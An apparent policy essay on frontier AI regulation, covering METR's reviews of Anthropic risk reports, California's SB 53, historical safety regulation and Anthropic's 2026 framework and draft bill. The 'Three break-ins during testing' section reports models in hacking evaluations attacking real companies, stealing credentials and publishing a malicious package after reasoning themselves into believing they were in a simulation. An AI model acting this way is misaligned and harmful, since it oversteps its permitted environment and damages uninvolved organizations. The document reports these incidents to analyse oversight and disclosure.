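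This is a difficult case for the idea that the state can punish lying without knowing what is safe. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was probably not a lie, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Noticing the problem required comparing the public text with the private one, which METR could do only because Anthropic let it.

Readers still can't check METR's work very well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made the findings harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

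The redactions did not hide METR's main conclusions, and the group could disclose where they mattered. Anthropic's reason for them also has some merit, because if the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the danger they describe. That supports showing them to officials in confidence, as Koonin proposed for other safety records, and perhaps to no one else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it.

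METR has worked under several sets of terms, which affect how much its reviews can show. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion, but a company with a veto may behave differently when the findings are worse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, but according to The Next Web it had not used that power.

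Five days after METR's November publications, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped prompt the statement, though securities law also gives companies strong reasons to be careful about what they tell investors. Under the text of version 3, crossing the threshold only required Anthropic to pursue goals in its own roadmap, so the admission had little effect on what the company had to do.

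### Three break-ins during testing

The July 2026 incidents are a clearer test of whether disclosure leads to action. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

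The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

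In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry where programmers get Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

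An internal research model caused the third. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the affected organizations had noticed. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted the same failure, and found all three incidents by the following day. This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that publication spreads good practice. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, told the organizations it could reach, promised to monitor test records continuously, and urged other developers to do similar reviews. A month later, Anthropic's follow-up post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described further changes and a planned review by METR.

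The incidents also exposed a gap in the RSP. The company's most serious public failures involved hacking, but five months earlier, in February, Version 3 had removed references to cyber operations without explanation. Earlier versions had only listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, so the removal probably changed little in practice.

### Whether the law required the report

SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report these incidents. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the events that developers must report. Two of them, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, are reportable only if they result in death or injury. Nobody accessed the weights here, and Anthropic reported no injuries. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing Anthropic reported came near the law's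 threshold for such a risk.

Only the fourth, a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, is open to argument. Mythos 5 deceived people who installed its package, but they were not its developer. Anthropic also says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately trying to escape. The company's post doesn't mention a legal duty to report or any regulator.

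Even a broader definition would not have required prompt reporting of the April break-in. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, according to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack. The break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and the 15 days would not have started during that time. The law punishes developers for hiding what they know, but it gives them little reason to look for incidents, because a company that never reviews its test records won't discover anything in them that it has to report.

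European law is less clear. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

### What the authorities did

Members of the US Congress responded first. Representative Greg Casar led a letter to Anthropic on August 10, and the company answered on August 24. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the answers insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for. It also had not said how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments, or whether it had told any government body about such events.

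Casar also put pressure on Anthropic by using OpenAI's disclosures as a specific standard. OpenAI's full technical report, published on August 26, acknowledged that an internal team had noticed its models' unauthorized communication in late May but had not escalated it. OpenAI had also quarantined the model at the center of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs and publish a similarly detailed report. He also repeated a question from his first letter, about whether anyone had seen warning signs before July 23.

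Casar had much less power to get answers. A letter from a member of Congress doesn't compel anyone, so he could only set a deadline of September 15. He also objected that, without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance that its normal safeguards would have blocked the attacks. That is a fair complaint, though Anthropic said it was protecting the affected organizations and would release more when it could.

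Agencies with enforcement powers acted later. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It used its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not depend on any AI transparency law.

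By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

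The disclosures reached people who could act on them. The link between disclosure and action is clearest in Europe, where the planned investigations concern the incidents the companies disclosed. It is less direct in the United States, because the FTC's inquiry also covers other matters. In both places, officials needed powers that a pure transparency mandate doesn't contain, and they took two to five months to start using those powers. That delay was tolerable for a database of several hundred rows, but officials would have much less time if a model helped someone start an epidemic.

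Anthropic searched its own records, found failures that nobody else had detected, and published them within a week. Subpoenas followed, and a European investigation is likely. Investigators were right to take an interest, but another company may conclude that it is safer not to look. A duty to monitor test environments would reduce that temptation, because a company that didn't look would be at fault.

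### What companies tell regulators

The incidents showed that a developer may not know what its own models have been doing. But Anthropic's argument required only that developers know more than officials do. A study of public comments offers some indirect evidence about how much of that knowledge reaches government. When a US agency plans a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit a written comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited.

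Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they did not supply more technical information than other groups. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

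Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups, as an earlier study of public health had found, but they did not find this in their data. Of businesses' citations to their own work, 64 percent were to research that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. That comparison includes only 117 business citations.

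The study is weak evidence against the premise that developers know best. It counts citations, and much of what a frontier developer knows isn't in anything it could cite. A company that described what it learned from months of drafting its own safety policy would score zero for that passage. The study also excluded reports attached to comments, where some companies may have put their data. Its business category covers every kind of company with an interest in AI, so a few frontier developers could differ greatly from the average without affecting it.

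Tran and colleagues give a reason to doubt that officials can get this knowledge just by asking for comments. They point out that the industry's low rate of citation is at odds with its calls for evidence-based policy. Businesses choose what to put in their comments and have little reason to include results that would justify stricter rules. If developers hold the best evidence, lawmakers will probably have to require them to share it and let someone else examine the originals, as METR did with the August report.

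## How other industries were regulated before their science was settled

Anthropic named aerospace and automobiles as mature industries suited to prescriptive rules. In July 2024 it had also said that enforcement before any harm might "make sense in a more mature industry where best practices are known". If regulation normally develops this way, older industries should have come under strict rules after their science had settled.

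Of Anthropic's two examples, cars fit its claim better than aircraft do. Congress required federal certificates for aircraft and pilots in 1926, when commercial flying in the United States had barely begun. Engineers were still discovering new ways for airliners to fail in 1954, when British investigators traced crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, to metal fatigue. Congress didn't authorize federal safety standards for cars until 1966, about 70 years after Americans started making them.

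### When a regulator should ask for a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a better guide than an industry's age by sorting rules according to the stage of a firm's work they control. A technology-based rule names the equipment or steps a firm must use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of a chemical in factory air, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Both are prescriptive, because an official picks the safeguard or the threshold. A management-based rule requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow it. Laws that require safety frameworks are management-based. According to *Regulatory Markets*, so is nearly all Western AI regulation so far.

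The choice of rule depends mainly on what the government can easily find out. If it can measure the result it cares about, or something closely correlated with it, it can set a performance standard. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, it can require a specific technology. When results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring firms to make plans, because firms know far more than officials about what works in their own operations.

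An industry's maturity matters here only indirectly, because older industries tend to have more stable technology and better measurements. There are exceptions. People have processed meat for thousands of years, yet in the 1990s American inspectors were still checking carcasses by sight and smell, which can't detect bacteria.

Frontier AI meets most of the conditions for plan-based rules. No one can count the epidemics a filter has prevented, capability evaluations are not yet a reliable substitute for that count, and the technology changes quickly. Security against theft is a partial exception, because attempted break-ins can test it.

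The condition that firms differ from one another is met much less clearly in frontier AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for plan-based regulation of AI, and the announcement of the paper, *The Future of AI Regulation* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2025), gives the variety of AI as a reason. This reason is convincing for AI in general, which includes medical scanners, chatbots and hiring software. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they train fairly similar models in fairly similar ways. For them, the argument for plan-based regulation depends on how fast the technology changes.

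Harvard researchers working on pollution law reached a similar list of conditions. According to EPA's 2004 progress report on their project, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, plan-based rules are also preferable under their model when ordinary regulation would require an agency to gather a lot of information, and when the extent of the risk is uncertain. Both conditions largely hold for frontier AI.

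This research mostly supports Anthropic's preference for frameworks that companies write themselves, but it gives much less support to the weak enforcement in Anthropic's 2025 outline.

### Who checks the plan

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm's choice in two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan, knowing the cost of planning, C, but only the expected value, E(M), of its profit or loss from carrying out the plan. Planning reveals the actual profit or loss, M, and the firm then decides whether to go ahead. The government can penalize a firm for failing to plan, for failing to follow its plan, or for both.

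| Planning | Carrying out the plan | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Pays: E(M) is more than C | Pays: M is positive | Nothing |
| Doesn't pay | Pays | Planning |
| Pays | Doesn't pay: M is negative | Carrying out the plan, with the planning open to inspection |
| Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is the most common. It probably describes frontier AI too, because safeguards such as Fable 5's biology filter are expensive, annoy customers, and mostly benefit people who aren't customers.

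Enforcing only the second step can make things worse. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. The expected gain, E(M), is therefore $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan.

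An AI company faces the same incentive when it decides whether to search its test records for break-ins. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but no official judges the quality of the assessments. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimize their own costs if a regulator can't evaluate the planning.

They also consider when officials should read the plans. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has fewer resources for the job, checks them during later inspections. Advance review is more useful when it is hard to specify beforehand what makes a plan acceptable, and more feasible when there are few sites to review. Both conditions apply to frontier developers. On this reasoning, immature science is a reason for officials to review safety frameworks before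 companies rely on them.

Coglianese and Lazer warn, however, that the conditions that rule out prescriptive standards also make it hard to define good management, and that vague criteria make it easier for firms to capture inspectors.

### Steamboat boilers

Boilers on American steamboats began exploding in the 1810s. By 1848 the Commissioner of Patents had counted 233 explosions, which had killed about 2,500 people. Engineers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed excess pressure or bad iron. Others believed that water touching red-hot plates turned into an explosive gas, or into steam so suddenly that no safety valve could release it.

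In the 1830s the federal government paid for experiments on steam boilers by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. Its investigators heated small boilers with glass windows and burst some boilers on purpose. Their results were strong evidence against the theory that gas forming inside boilers made them explode, but people went on believing it for decades.

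Congress passed its first boiler law in July 1838, less than three months after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed more than 100 people at Cincinnati. The law required an inspection every six months but did not tell inspectors how to test a boiler or when to reject one. It also required owners to hire skilled engineers, without defining skill. It relied heavily on liability, since a court would treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This reliance on liability resembled the deterrence that Anthropic proposed in July 2024.

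Congress's first steamboat safety law worked badly. Explosions killed hundreds more people in the 1840s, and after another run of disasters Congress passed a much stricter law in 1852. Inspectors had to test each passenger steamer's boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which the law generally limited to 110 pounds per square inch. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and a board of supervising inspectors met every year to set common rules. Deaths from explosions fell markedly over the following years, but in 1865, after a hasty boiler repair, an explosion on the badly overloaded *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people.

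The 1852 steamboat law is good evidence against the claim that prescriptive rules must wait for settled science. Engineers still disagreed about why boilers exploded, but a boiler that had just held water at 165 pounds per square inch was less likely to burst at 110, whichever theory was right. The test was cheap and measured the boiler's strength directly. An AI law could similarly require test attacks on a company's servers, but there is no equivalent test for whether a model would help someone start an epidemic.

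The failure of the 1838 steamboat law is weaker evidence against liability for AI, because steamboat owners were often small businesses that couldn't pay for a disaster. Frontier developers are much richer, though liability for an epidemic could bankrupt them too.

### Drugs

American drug law became stricter in stages. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?* that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect products already on the market and remove them. For medicines, the law mostly regulated labels. Makers had to disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol and opium, and could not mislabel a product, but they did not have to test it.

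Even the ban on false statements was narrow. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about what a medicine contained but not false claims that the medicine cured cancer. Congress banned false claims of a cure the next year, but prosecutors had to prove an intent to defraud, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could escape conviction. SB 53's exception is narrower, because it protects a statement made in good faith only if the statement was also reasonable.

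In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law hadn't required the company to test the mixture for safety. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The following year, Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object in time, the maker could start selling the drug.

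Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling them.

Toxicology was still fairly crude when Congress passed the 1938 drug law, but the law made companies do more of it. By 1962 researchers had been running modern randomized trials for more than a decade, so when Congress demanded proof of effectiveness, it had some idea of what that proof would look like. Carpenter and Ezell stress that drug regulation depended heavily on advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. That supports Anthropic's view that some requirements have to wait until the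 science matures.

Required testing can also speed up the science. Carpenter and Ezell explain that when a regulator sets a higher bar for release than a company would, the company has a reason to test more and follow the regulator's methods. Even after an approval, the company will want to stay on good terms with the regulator because it needs permission for its next product, which is often the most profitable. Frontier developers also depend on a stream of new products, so an approval requirement might influence them in the same way.

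But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets the conditions for such a system yet. A drug regulator approves an identifiable molecule, knows to look for harms such as liver damage, and can often estimate their frequency from large numbers of patients. Retraining an AI model or connecting it to new software can change it, and no one can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules could overcome some of these obstacles, though this took most of a century in drug regulation.

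Even an experienced agency struggles to get all the tests it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

### Chemical plants and food

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. There was no simple test for a safe plant, and American plants varied widely. In 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write management rules for sites that handled large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and OSHA issued them in 1992.

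According to Coglianese and Lazer, a plant must analyze what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by danger, and write operating procedures for normal work and emergencies. It must certify the procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years. By 2003 these requirements covered more than 25,000 sites. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a similar rule, with unannounced inspections, to protect people who live near the plants.

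These rules are more specific than SB 53. The EPA's version lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. Both agencies could write such requirements without knowing the safest design for every plant.

Serious accidents still happened. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which OSHA's rule covered, killed 15 workers in 2005. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, and killed another 15 people. OSHA had left that chemical off its list. Even a plan-based rule can fail to cover a danger if its drafters define the hazards too narrowly. Anthropic's 2025 outline had the same weakness because it left out cyberattacks.

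Food safety provides better evidence about whether officials can check plans. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, monitor them and record what they did. In 2000 and 2001 it reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete.

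The department had inspectors in every plant it regulated. According to Coglianese and Lazer, these inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans they already had. The FDA did no better with seafood processors, which it visited once a year. In about half of those visits, the product line it had come to inspect wasn't running.

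Transparency mandates also rely on officials to compare a company's conduct with its plan. Officials judged the meat plants this way even though many of the plans were inadequate. An AI agency would have far fewer companies to examine, but it would still need people who could find what a plan had left out.

Besides relying on plans, the Department of Agriculture tested meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against fixed limits. Coglianese and Lazer say that these tests would not have been enough on their own, because inspectors could sample only a little of the meat and some of it had to ship before the results came back. But the limited testing was still a useful check on the plans.

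### Measured effects

Simple comparisons over time suggest that plan-based rules work, but Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't account for other causes. *Salmonella* in meat fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the new food rules. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but that period starts five years before OSHA issued its rule.

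State laws on toxic chemicals allow a better test. During the 1990s, 14 states required factories to study their use of these chemicals and plan reductions, without ordering any particular reduction. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 factories and compared those under such laws with factories elsewhere. Factories that had to plan cut their total toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place.

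Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, estimated that state pollution-prevention programs cut a factory's average annual releases by 11% to 15%. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and used differences in when states started the programs. The programs included technical advice, education, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of planning duties.

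Bui and Kapon also found that factories learned how to reduce pollution mainly from others in the same industry, even distant ones. That supports Anthropic's prediction that good safety practices will spread between developers. But fees and penalties for non-reporting affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If the same is true of AI companies, penalties will have the least effect where officials can't check what a company reports.

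These results may also exaggerate what planning can do for AI safety. Massachusetts did not make factories follow their plans, yet about 80% of those surveyed carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state designed the process to find changes that made economic sense for the factory, such as saving money by using less solvent. An AI developer usually saves nothing by blocking dangerous questions.

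The evidence on disclosure alone is less clear. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which required manufacturers to report their releases of about 300 chemicals to a public database. Reported releases fell by 46% over 11 years, but nobody had tracked them before, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong effects from the inventory and two that found little or none. The Clean Air Act separately regulated chemicals that made up about half of the reported releases by weight, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of disclosure.

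Some of the decline may also have been an illusion. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, so a factory that dropped just below the threshold disappeared from the data. In Massachusetts, this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline, according to the progress report that EPA published. Rankings of factories by quartile may have been wrong 45% of the time. A government that learns about AI mainly from company reports could make similar mistakes if developers can avoid reporting by staying just under a threshold.

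Binding limits can achieve much more when officials can measure the result. Gray and Shadbegian studied about 150 pulp and paper mills under a 1998 EPA rule. Chloroform releases fell by nearly the 99% the agency had predicted, though some other air pollutants fell by less than it expected. Mills resemble one another and inspectors can measure chloroform, so conditions were close to ideal for a prescriptive rule. The result is weak evidence of what a fixed limit on biological risk from AI would achieve.

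### Learning from accidents

None of these legislatures waited for a complete scientific explanation. The boiler law of 1852 and the drug law of 1938 show that officials can require tests while experts still disagree about a lot. But these cases probably make early regulation look better than it is, because people remember the laws that worked. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and set a speed limit of four miles an hour. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the restrictions later covered the first cars, and Parliament didn't lift them until 1896. Anthropic feared something similar from SB 1047, and this case comes from one of the two industries it had chosen as examples.

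Harm in these industries was frequent but limited in scale. Boilers exploded several times a year, and bad food was killing about 5,000 Americans annually when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. Officials could investigate each failure, change the rules and see whether the next year was better. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that such gradual learning may not work for the most severe AI risks, because the first disaster could be hard to recover from. Those risks may therefore call for stricter regulation from the start.

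Regulators can learn about dangers without a catastrophe at home. The Franklin Institute burst boilers on purpose, and Congress tightened American drug law after a disaster that had mostly happened abroad. AI companies can attack their own safeguards and study near misses such as the break-ins of 2026. But such tests cover only the failures their designers think of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, official stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

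These industries also learned slowly. Congress took 14 years to replace the weak steamboat boiler law of 1838, and hundreds of people died in the meantime, but the death toll of any one explosion was limited to roughly the number of people on board.

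## Anthropic's 2026 turn to mandatory testing

Whereas Congress passed its stricter steamboat and drug laws after people had died, Anthropic asked for stricter AI law in June 2026 because of the hacking ability of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described that ability as a danger to banks, infrastructure and national security. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and that transparency should give way to binding regulation.

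He did not claim that anyone had worked out the right safeguards. In the Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay, Anthropic still called frontier AI evaluation a young discipline and named no filter, trial or capability threshold that developers would have to use. So Anthropic had become much surer about the risks but hardly any surer about the safeguards.

### What had become clearer

Amodei uses the same distinction to defend the earlier policy. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, a law written ahead of time would probably have missed the most important dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write rules aimed at the worst risks once the risks became "more definite".

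That is a condition for moving beyond transparency. Critics had complained that such a condition was missing, and Amodei stated it only when he thought it had been met. It differs from the condition in Anthropic's August 2024 letter, which tied prescriptive rules to better-established best practices. The two are compatible, because a legislature can order companies to test for a danger once it believes the danger is real, and wait longer before deciding which safeguard to order.

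However, Mythos Preview provided much more evidence of danger from cyberattacks than of other dangers. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. The biological forecast soon held up, since by August Anthropic reported that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a weapon. The autonomy forecast is harder to judge because July's break-ins happened during hacking exercises that Anthropic had set.

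The decisive evidence did not come from a transparency mandate either. SB 53 had been in force for about five months, and Amodei cites nothing that a company disclosed because a law required it. Anthropic had built the model and could observe its behavior directly. Five months is too short a trial for this to count heavily against disclosure laws.

Amodei asks for five things:

- compulsory outside testing of models above a computing threshold
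- a government power to block or reverse releases that present unacceptable risks
- evaluators that are either a public agency or private bodies under government inspection
- strong security for model weights
- prompt reporting of incidents

He also writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need more aggressive rules, but adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He names no test result that would show that such rules were needed, and the earlier argument for delaying prescriptive rules had the same gap.

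### Regulating the danger that remains

Anthropic builds its framework around how much risk remains once a developer's own safeguards are in place. A law that limits this remaining risk can require safety without prescribing particular safeguards. The developer chooses the safeguards, and someone else checks whether the remaining risk is low enough.

The framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Anthropic says that training dangerous models may require less computing power in the future, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might work better.

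Developers would have to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's July 2025 outline left out cyberattacks but covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testing duties no longer mention those weapons, although the broader definition of catastrophic risk still follows California's. Anthropic wrote these two rather different lists in under a year, which is decent evidence for Amodei's warning about fixed lists. Anthropic says the new list may need to change too.

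For the developer whose model might help a novice make a biological weapon, regular risk reports would set out what its models can do in biology, who might misuse them and how, what the developer does to stop that, and how much risk remains. Under Anthropic's demanding standard for the public version, outsiders should be able to follow most of the reasoning and judge the level of risk much as someone who had seen everything would. Anthropic's August report arguably fell short of this, because the company expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

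The developer would also have to bring in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the most capable models and question staff. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the evidence, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The developer could generally restrict what the evaluator published only to protect confidential information. METR did much of this for Anthropic by agreement in 2026, and the framework would make it compulsory for every covered developer. The review requirement is the biggest advance on the 2025 outline, under which companies certified themselves.

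Anthropic acknowledges the weak point, which is that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator. It calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. It also suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from a common industry fund, and building a government body that could eventually do the evaluations itself. But it recommends these as steps to explore, and mostly describes them as things that "could" be done.

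The framework still depends on measuring risk. An evaluator can recognize poor evidence without a mature science, as METR did with Anthropic's February report. Deciding whether good but incomplete evidence shows a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" is much harder, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant". The framework is therefore more useful for identifying careless developers than for deciding close cases.

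### The options for blocking a model

Anthropic offered legislators several ways to stop a release and did not choose among them. In each, an agency reviews the published documents and looks for one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
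4. The developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards running.

An official could establish any of the first three grounds without knowing how to measure biological risk, just as aviation inspectors can bar an aircraft from flying because it missed an inspection, without proving that it will crash. These grounds are the cleverest part of the framework because they make uncertainty a reason to hold a model back until someone has examined it properly.

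The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic says legislators could guard against abuse of these powers by making the agency go to court for every remedy, forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk, and requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

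In the strictest of these versions, the agency itself orders a stop and the developer can appeal. In the lightest, the agency can only sue, and only after the developer or its chosen evaluator has put a damaging finding in writing. A developer that rated its own risk as low, hired an agreeable evaluator and completed its paperwork would be unlikely to be sued under the lightest version.

Anthropic proposed letting the agency act immediately if a catastrophe was imminent, with its order lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the proposal, the agency could also act when no catastrophe was imminent, but not immediately.

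### The leaked draft

Over the summer, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable, showing Anthropic what an unregulated power to block models could look like. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the controls made Anthropic withdraw public access to the model entirely. LawAI described the decision as an abrupt, de facto licensing regime and an urgent reason for Congress to write a proper framework.

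On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the story, including Politico's account that the export controls came out of a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework.

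The draft bill was unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, read all 37 pages and found an empty findings section, blanks for some penalties and time limits, and three candidate titles. The draft was last edited on September 29 and does not mention Anthropic by name.

Most of its duties resembled those in the June framework. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, issue a report with each new model, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would assess the developers and their models every 180 days. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

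The power to block was much narrower than readers of the framework would have expected. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

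Those numbers come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and report. Under that law, the risks need only be foreseeable and material. Under the draft, the government can't stop anything unless the risk reaches the same numbers and is also imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be far too high for government action, and none of the summer's break-ins would have come near it.

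The draft also seems to have lost the framework's best answer to the immaturity of the field, which was that some grounds for blocking a model need no science. A missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator or a lack of access can't justify a block if the government can block a model only for an imminent risk, though they might still lead to penalties.

### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with a bill already before the House. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, another sponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving an earlier draft of the bill.

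The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. It defines catastrophic risk using the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Companies still choose their safeguards, but an agency decides what an acceptable plan must contain.

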